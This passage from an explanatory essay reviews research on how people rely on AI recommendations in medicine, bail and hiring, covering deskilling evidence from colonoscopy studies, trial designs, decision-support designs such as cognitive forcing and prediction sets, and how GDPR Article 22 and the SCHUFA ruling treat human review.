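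Other explanations concern people's attitudes. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people want to feel useful, underestimate AI's accuracy and trust human judgement more. The researchers who ran the GPT-4 trial suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test these explanations. Playford and colleagues thought that entrenched habits made experienced cardiologists harder to influence, but the difference between more and less experienced cardiologists was not statistically significant.

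None of these studies tests the explanations against each other. An experiment could do so by giving judges and laypeople the same case files, with or without facts that the algorithm lacks, and recommendations that are sometimes wrong. The results would affect how a court should handle overrides. If judges override because they know more, the court should leave them free to do so and record the facts they used. If they disagree with the threshold, the court should change it or debate it openly. Training judges to trust the system would make sense only if they were rejecting recommendations that were right given the facts and the court's own view of which errors are worse.

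## What repeated reliance does to skill

Most experiments on recommendations last a few hours, but a doctor may work with the same system for years. Her own judgement can change in that time, which can affect how well she catches the system's mistakes.

### Less practice and harder cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave an operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it and seeing the results. An operator who only watches gets out of practice, then has to step in when conditions are unusual and the work is hardest. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, which their successors would never do. She also thought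 the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 admission decisions a year. If she estimates each patient's risk herself and later learns what happened, she has 1,000 chances to correct her judgement. The hospital then installs a system that is right in 950 cases. If she thinks through only 100 cases herself and accepts any plausible recommendation in the rest, she loses nine-tenths of her practice at estimating risk, yet the hospital still relies on her to catch the system's 50 errors. A better system, with ten errors a year, would need correcting less often but would also give her fewer chances to learn what its errors look like. Her position is in one way worse than the plant operator's, because failing machinery often sets off an alarm, while a wrong recommendation looks just like a right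 one.

This argument does not show how fast judgement fades, or whether a doctor with decades of experience loses any.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The centres then used it on some days and not on others.

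The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

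A change in workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking at the bowel wall, so they could not check whether doctors had hurried. They did adjust for patients' sex and age, but split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or older.

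The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, even if nothing has changed.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, down from 28.4 per cent before the system arrived, though this difference could be chance. The doctors may have become so much less attentive, even when using AI, that the system could not make up for it. Or a change in workload or patients may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without AI. The study did not include similar clinics that never installed AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

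It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at a rate of 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. This is reassuring, but the rates are based on only about 49 and 41 growths, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers call it hypothesis-generating. Sánchez similarly rates the finding as a "signal", his term for a result that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

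### Later studies without a decline

Two later studies did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. Only changes within a row are comparable, because the Polish rates count adenomas of any size and the Norwegian rates count polyps (growths of any type) of at least 5 millimetres.

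| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' results barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and seemed to keep some of that gain afterwards, but the lasting gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Their last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps.

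The Norwegian study is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. The less experienced group also had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, so one would expect them to improve. If they did not, AI may have held back their learning, but nobody can tell without comparing them with similar doctors who never used AI.

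Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two countries. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may be strong during use and fade afterwards. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on. They suspect that doctors wait for the system's marks instead of searching. A doctor with that habit may still be able to search, and might start doing so again within days.

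A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so that assisted and unassisted examinations ran side by side, as in Poland. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss of skill, and this study also had no comparison group that never used the AI.

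Together, these studies do not establish that using AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. They provide some evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but little evidence about trainees who use AI from their first week.

### Learning the system's mistakes

People may also learn something false from a system. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, and some received suggestions from an AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of image. When the suggestions stopped, those participants kept making the same errors as the AI.

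Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, also point to experimental evidence that people reproduce an AI's biases when they later judge unaided. Unlike the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, this would not necessarily be cured by more practice, because someone who has learned the wrong rule can keep applying it for years unless she finds out which of her answers were wrong. The participants in such a simulation start with little knowledge of their own, so the result is a better guide to trainees than to experts. If a hospital tests a system by comparing it with its doctors, and they have already picked up the system's errors, their agreement with it is not evidence that it is right.

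The form of the advice may affect how much people keep thinking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) summarises his comparison of systems that give direct answers with ones that support a person's own deliberation. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

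Spatola's result bears more directly on human review than the colonoscopy studies do. Those studies measured how well doctors worked with the AI off, but a reviewer usually sees the system's answer and needs to notice when it is wrong. A doctor could keep her unaided skill and still stop using it whenever a recommendation appears. Detecting this requires a test in which the system is on and some of its advice is wrong.

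### What a trial of repeated exposure would measure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use. They define four effects, each of which compares people with different histories at the same moment. This table uses invented figures to show how the effects fit together six months into a trial.

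| Doctor's earlier cases | Today's cases | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70 |
| Without AI | With AI | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 77 |
| With AI | Without AI | 64 |

The immediate effect is what AI does for someone using it for the first time, here 80 − 70 = 10. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from being used to it, here 77 − 80 = −3. The global effect compares constant use with no use at all, and is the sum of the other two:

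global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 3 = 7.

The skilling effect is the performance of people who have just lost access to the AI minus that of people who never had it, which here is 64 − 70 = −6. A negative value means that people became worse at working alone after using the AI, and a positive value means that they learned something from it.

Suppose a trial gives half the doctors AI throughout and the other half none, and at six months it correctly finds a gain of 7 from using AI. The hospital would not know from this result that the benefit was shrinking, or that the doctors using AI had become worse at working without it.

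Other trials assign AI case by case, so the same doctor uses it for some patients and not for others. The unassisted cases then come from doctors who are used to AI. If this partial use changed them as much as constant use would, the trial would show a gain of 13, from 64 to 77, which is nearly twice the real one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier colonoscopy trials overstated the benefit of AI in this way. In Poland, comparing only the colonoscopies done after AI was introduced makes it look helpful, at 25.3 per cent with AI against 22.4 per cent without, but both rates were lower than the rate before its introduction.

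The Dane County trial of bail decisions also assigned its printouts case by case. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the trial's researchers found no evidence that earlier printouts had affected the judge's later decisions, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

As people get used to a system, they may trust it too much, tire of its false alarms or learn when it is reliable. In Virginia, judges followed risk scores less over time. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews alongside the figures, because the figures show the same shrinking benefit whether people have begun to accept every recommendation or ignore every one.

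To measure all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Researchers would randomly assign people to have AI throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. In each period after the first, they could compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it. Those who stop remain in the trial without AI, so researchers could also see whether a lost skill returns.

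The design needs many participants, because a trial with five periods has ten groups and only some of them help to estimate the overall benefit in any one period. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is hard to ensure with a chatbot whose maker keeps updating it. Finally, it assumes that one person's use of the algorithm does not affect a colleague's decisions, which is hard to ensure among trainees who discuss their cases.

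A hospital could more easily test people periodically with the AI off, as Di Santi and Florida suggest, and divide the change in their scores by the time between tests. A fall from 70 to 64 over six months would be a loss of one point a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, with no human participants. Without a comparison group, this test would also share the Polish study's weakness, because scores can fall for reasons other than AI, but the hospital would still learn that something was wrong.

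### Whether the lost skill matters

Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to others. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel or to decide which growths matter. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors used their attention in this way, so this is only a possibility.

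AI assistance can also do enough good to outweigh some loss of unaided skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which readings with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readings, and the work of reading the scans fell by 44 per cent. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, covers a study of more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection was about 4 percentage points higher at hospitals that had AI available. The study compared whole hospitals, so its comparison group was not made up of doctors who had grown used to AI and then had to work without it.

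A rough calculation shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 points whenever it is on, and that regular use lowers it by 6 points, the disputed Polish figure, whenever it is off. If a clinic uses AI in a share *a* of its examinations, the average change is

4a − 6(1 − a) = 10a − 6,

which is positive when *a* is above 0.6. A clinic that uses AI nearly all the time would gain even if the Polish result were entirely right. One that can afford it for only half its patients would lose.

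An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said one side might ask "who cares" about the doctors' skill if more cancers are found, while the other might answer that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. An AI that improves detection on average can be regularly wrong about a group of patients, and finding those patients takes someone who can still judge a case without it.

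Whether losing a skill matters depends on what the person is still expected to do. A doctor can safely forget how to calculate a risk score by hand if the hospital has tested the software and has a plan for when it fails. But she still needs to be able to see that a man is much sicker than "5% risk: discharge" suggests, because that is how she would catch the error. She also needs to be able to find out whether he wants to go home, and to explain to his family why she agreed with the recommendation. If she is responsible for the decision, she has to be able to defend these parts of it.

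Estimating a patient's risk and recognizing when a patient is very sick may be hard to separate as skills. A doctor learns what a very sick patient looks like partly by guessing how sick each one is and later finding out whether she was right. If she leaves all the guessing to the system, she may lose both skills. The danger is greater for trainees, who could finish their training without ever having decided unaided whether to send someone home. A hospital that trains doctors this way should not count their signatures as a check on the system, even if they sign every order.

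## Ways of presenting options that keep the person judging

A hospital that worries about trainees leaving every estimate to the system could hide the system's estimate until they have written down their own. It could also change the advice, for example by listing several likely answers instead of one, or by showing the evidence for each answer without recommending one. These designs take effort to use, and some make people less likely to accept good advice.

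### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves about a case. Doctors already use checklists and pauses for reflection to interrupt snap diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions with AI advice. People either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

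The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. The table shows how often participants identified it.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
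| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. People in the forcing groups picked the AI's wrong ingredient 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the advice at once. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

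Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Only a quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the figures imply that, when the AI was right, people were right about 67 per cent of the time in the forcing designs and 72 per cent in the others. This is a rough calculation, and the difference may be noise. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time.

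Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff preference is a poor guide for a hospital choosing a design. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among other people the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that could be chance.

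### Heart sounds and a failing system

A system can also fail completely, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first helps doctors cope when this happens. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

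The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. Half saw its recommendation before they heard each sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90 per cent were right for the first ten sounds, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

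The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block of ten to 58.3 per cent in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The figures for working without the AI come from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing its advice. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so the advice led some of the group to abandon right answers they had already given.

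Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52.1 per cent of the time, and the group that saw the advice first was right 64.6 per cent of the time. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

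The group that answered first also became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who had heard about the 96 per cent doubted themselves instead of the AI.

The trial has several limits. Each group had only 24 people, and each block only ten sounds. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, though tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline because the first answers stayed steady. A system that is always wrong is unusual, since one that guessed would be right about half the time. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which of them caused its results.

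The trial still weakens the case for answering first as a protection against a broken system. It did not test whether hospitals could also use doctors' first answers to detect malfunctions. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with a 90 per cent accurate AI in about 26 cases out of 100, and with one that is always wrong in 80. She might attribute a run of disagreements to her own mistakes, but a hospital that compared many doctors' first answers with the system's output could see that disagreements had increased. Schlicker and colleagues argue more generally that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

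### Advice fitted to what the person knows

A designer can also change the advice to suit what the person already knows, whereas cognitive forcing leaves the advice as it is. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with a hiring game in which 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants, who were either good or bad.

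Participants saw which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm received the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Participants knew that all the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. A perfectly rational person who knew only the role or only the personality type would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

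One algorithm gave the advice that would have been most accurate if people had always followed it. It recommended hiring type E because at least half of type E applicants were good. But that figure included the engineers, whom participants could judge without help, and most of the other type E applicants were bad. A second algorithm excluded the engineers and therefore recommended against type E. This was the only difference between the two. The second algorithm's advice would have been less accurate if people had always followed it, but participants tended to overrule it for engineers.

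Two further versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, leaving participants to decide from the role alone.

| Advice | Right decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate if always followed | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Fitted to the applicants people were unsure about | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Fitted, and silent on types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

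The most successful version always gave a recommendation, but its lead over the fitted version that sometimes gave none could be due to chance. The experiment supports fitting advice to the cases where people need help, but does not show that withholding it in other cases improves results further. People also overrode the fitted advice more often than the advice designed to be followed, so a company that treated overrides as a sign of failure would have chosen the worse system.

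In theory, a rational person using the fitted version with silences would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. Participants did much worse, partly because their own choices were inconsistent. Without advice, they hired roughly 60 per cent of the sales applicants, the same share as were good. Picking that 60 per cent at random would be right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for hiring everyone. Many participants also misunderstood the advice. Of the 961 who received any, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong.

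The game's designers knew exactly what participants could see, but a hospital doesn't know everything a doctor notices. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system learn from doctors' past mistakes. The hospital would use decisions doctors made before they had the system, and group patients with similar records. If the patients doctors sent home from a group would on average have done better in hospital, the system recommends admitting similar patients. If the patients they admitted would on average have done better at home, it recommends discharge. If neither change would help, it gives no advice.

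The method assumes that doctors are at least as likely to accept advice when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right. It also requires an estimate of how patients would have done under the choice the doctor did not make, which raises the selective labels problem again. When the system gives no advice, a doctor may assume that nothing is wrong, which could cause errors of omission.

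### Short lists with a stated error rate

A prediction set is a short list of options built to contain the right one with a stated frequency. The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each option a probability. Suppose the hospital wants a list of possible causes of breathlessness that includes the true cause for 90 per cent of patients. It selects 99 past patients whose diagnoses are now known and whose records were not used to fit the model.

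1. For each past patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Pick the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past patients and α is the share of lists that may miss the true diagnosis. Here this is 100 × 0.90, or the 90th score.
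4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose own score is no higher than that one.

If the 90th score is 0.80, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 to be on the list. For the 82-year-old man, the model might give these figures.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
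| Blood clot in the lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees two diagnoses. If the model had given heart failure 0.90, she would have seen only one, so the length of the list indicates how uncertain the model's prediction is. The method works because a new patient who resembles the other 99 is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the hundred scores. The chance that his true diagnosis has a score no higher than the 90th lowest is therefore at least 90 per cent, even if the model's probabilities are poor.

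The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each one. In this case the model's probabilities for the two listed diagnoses add up to only 0.80. The lists could contain the true diagnosis for 95 per cent of 900 ordinary patients and only 45 per cent of 100 unusual ones, and the average would still be 90 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes after the hospital has set the cut-off.

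Conformal prediction in this form also treats every missed diagnosis as equally bad. The doctor's list leaves out the clot, which has a probability of 5 per cent. Under the earlier rule for thresholds, she should test for it if missing a clot is more than 19 times as bad as a needless test, and she might well think it is.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists with lists that always contained the model's top three answers. The two kinds of list included the right answer about equally often. In the main experiment, 450 people identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They could choose answers outside the list. In all three tasks, people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given the top three answers, but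 not consistently faster.

The benefit was greatest when the list had only one answer, so much of it may have come from clear advice on easy cases. People with conformal lists were more accurate than the model's first choice at naming objects, but less accurate in the other two tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the model's first choice.

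A strict version of the design lets people choose only from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared it with a lenient version that included the option "Other". Their 2,751 participants sorted pictures into 16 categories. Without help, people were right 76 per cent of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time. The strict version gave better results than the lenient one across the range of useful list lengths. Presumably people using the lenient version chose "Other" more often when the list contained the right answer than when it did not.

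These participants were sorting pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. A doctor with the strict version could not record a clot missing from the list, even if she had just seen the patient's swollen calf. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study cases in which the list causes people to fail when they would have been right alone. Their method lets a designer limit how often this happens, but they found that doing so also reduces average accuracy. A strict list also removes the doctor's discretion, so a hospital that used one could not say she was free to overrule the system.

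It is unclear how the doctor should use a lenient list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to decide from a conformal list is not well defined. Someone with reliable probabilities, however, can weigh them against how harmful each error would be. The man's list would look the same if the model had given heart failure a probability of 0.41 and pneumonia 0.39. Showing the probabilities beside the names would help, provided they are reliable.

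The method also needs past cases with a known right answer. Records may show whether a patient had pneumonia, but not whether "admit" was the right choice for someone who wanted to be at home. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the idea to a series of actions, using an AI agent's estimate of each action's value, so someone has to decide how to measure that value.

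### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that decision-support systems should show the evidence for and against each option a person is considering, instead of recommending an answer and then justifying it. He calls this approach "evaluative AI". He accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

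One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a finding is among people with a given diagnosis and among everyone else:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding, given this diagnosis) / P(finding, given any other diagnosis)].

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60 per cent of breathless patients with heart failure have swollen ankles, compared with 20 per cent of other breathless patients. Swollen ankles have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10 per cent of the heart failure patients have a fever, compared with 40 per cent of the others, a fever has a weight of about −1.4. For a patient with both, the total is −0.3, which counts slightly against heart failure. Adding the weights assumes that the two findings are unrelated within each group of patients. A doctor who sees the weights separately can discount the fever if she knows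 the patient was recently vaccinated.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the prices of twelve houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence but not which answer it supported, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels.

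| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence only, answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, answer hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices gave the most accurate estimates of how likely each price was, and they took no longer than the others. Those who saw evidence without knowing what it supported often ignored it.

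Testing this design with an AI that is wrong half the time makes it look better than it would with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, replacing its answer with evidence on all three prices would, in every 100 cases, stop people agreeing with it in about 2 where it was wrong and about 6 where it was right. The two effects would be equal if the AI were right about 76 per cent of the time. The true balance point is probably lower, because a person who rejects the AI's wrong price can still choose the other wrong one.

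Evidence can also mislead. In a second experiment, where participants explained their choices, all the evidence about a medium price for one expensive house supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium. Leaving out the model's recommendation did not protect them, because the evidence came from the same mistaken model.

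There are still few tests with experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows the evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin image. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends this approach for experts who have time to explore the options and must account for their decisions. It also warns that many people may prefer a simple recommendation because it takes less effort.

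The question on the screen may matter as much as the evidence. When Warren and colleagues piloted their fact-checking study, they asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the source documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research. They had watched only three people by then, but it makes sense that the wording would matter. Asking a doctor "What should happen to this patient?" instead of "Do you accept this recommendation?" directs the doctor's attention to the patient rather than the system.

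### Qualifying a forecast

In many organisations, an expert prepares a model's output before decision-makers see it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study of two regional planning organisations in the western United States. Both used UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a policy might affect housing, jobs and traffic over the next 20 years. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed planners and modellers for more than 72 hours.

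Planners at one organisation, which the researchers call Ocean, showed the public detailed 3D scenes and spoke of what "will happen". People became absorbed in the scenes and began to treat them as reality. They also stopped seeing a need for the planners, who lost influence over the decisions. At the other organisation, Mountain, planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and presented the program as one tool among several. People there distinguished the model from the future it was meant to represent, and still relied on the planners to interpret it.

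The researchers studied only two organisations, so they cannot rule out that other differences between them explain the results. They examined how certain the forecasts seemed and whether experts kept their authority, not whether either region made better plans. Experts can also keep authority they do not deserve. Mountain limited the public's role in the modelling, which may have prevented false certainty but also made the planners' assumptions harder to challenge. Showing several possible futures, with the assumptions behind each, might convey the uncertainty without limiting that role.

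### Which failure each design addresses

A hospital choosing among these designs first needs to know how its doctors go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Design that addresses it | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor reads the advice before forming a view | Answering first | Time, and a doctor who can judge the case alone |
| The advice does not help where she is unsure | Fitted advice | Records of mistakes made without advice |
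| A single answer hides other likely ones | Prediction set | Past cases with a known right answer |
| She accepts a verdict without weighing the reasons | Evidence for and against each option | Sound evidence and the effort to compare it |
| People mistake a forecast for a fact | Qualified presentation | An expert who is open about the model's limits |

A hospital needs to know how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If the system is very accurate, having staff answer first or hiding its recommendation could cause more errors than it prevents, though this may still be worthwhile if the prevented errors are much more serious. The hospital could limit the added errors by using these designs only for dangerous decisions or cases in which the model reports low confidence. But a faulty model may report high confidence when it is wrong, so the hospital would still have to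 check its results separately.

Neither a prediction set nor a display of evidence can include an option that nobody gave the model, such as a visit from a nurse. Asking the doctor to write down her plan for the patient in her own words, before she sees the model's output, at least gives her a chance to think of it.

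## What the law asks of human reviewers, and whether review works

The main laws on automated decisions mostly deal with whether a person took part in the decision and had the authority to change it. They leave it to a hospital, for example, to decide whether doctors should write down their plans before seeing the model's output. The laws rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes, but many of the experiments give reason to doubt that this will happen.

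### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

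The word "solely" seems to exclude recommendations, since a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency predicts whether people will repay from how others with similar characteristics behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and erase some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the decisions.

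The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

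The judgment did not settle OQ's case. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using it. Whether a score plays a determining role depends largely on how lenders behave, which SCHUFA does not control. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another interviews those applicants and accepts a third of them, the same score could count as a decision at the first bank and only as advice at the second.

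It is also hard to measure how strongly someone draws on a score. A bank that refuses 90 of 100 low-scoring applicants might have refused most of them anyway after reading their files. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched most recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. A court will seldom know what a bank would have decided without the score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its guide to human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), does not claim to interpret the law. It suggests that, as a precaution, an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the decision is automated and apply safeguards accordingly. The guide cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence,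 in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not prove that the officers had stopped thinking, but it is a good reason to check whether they had.

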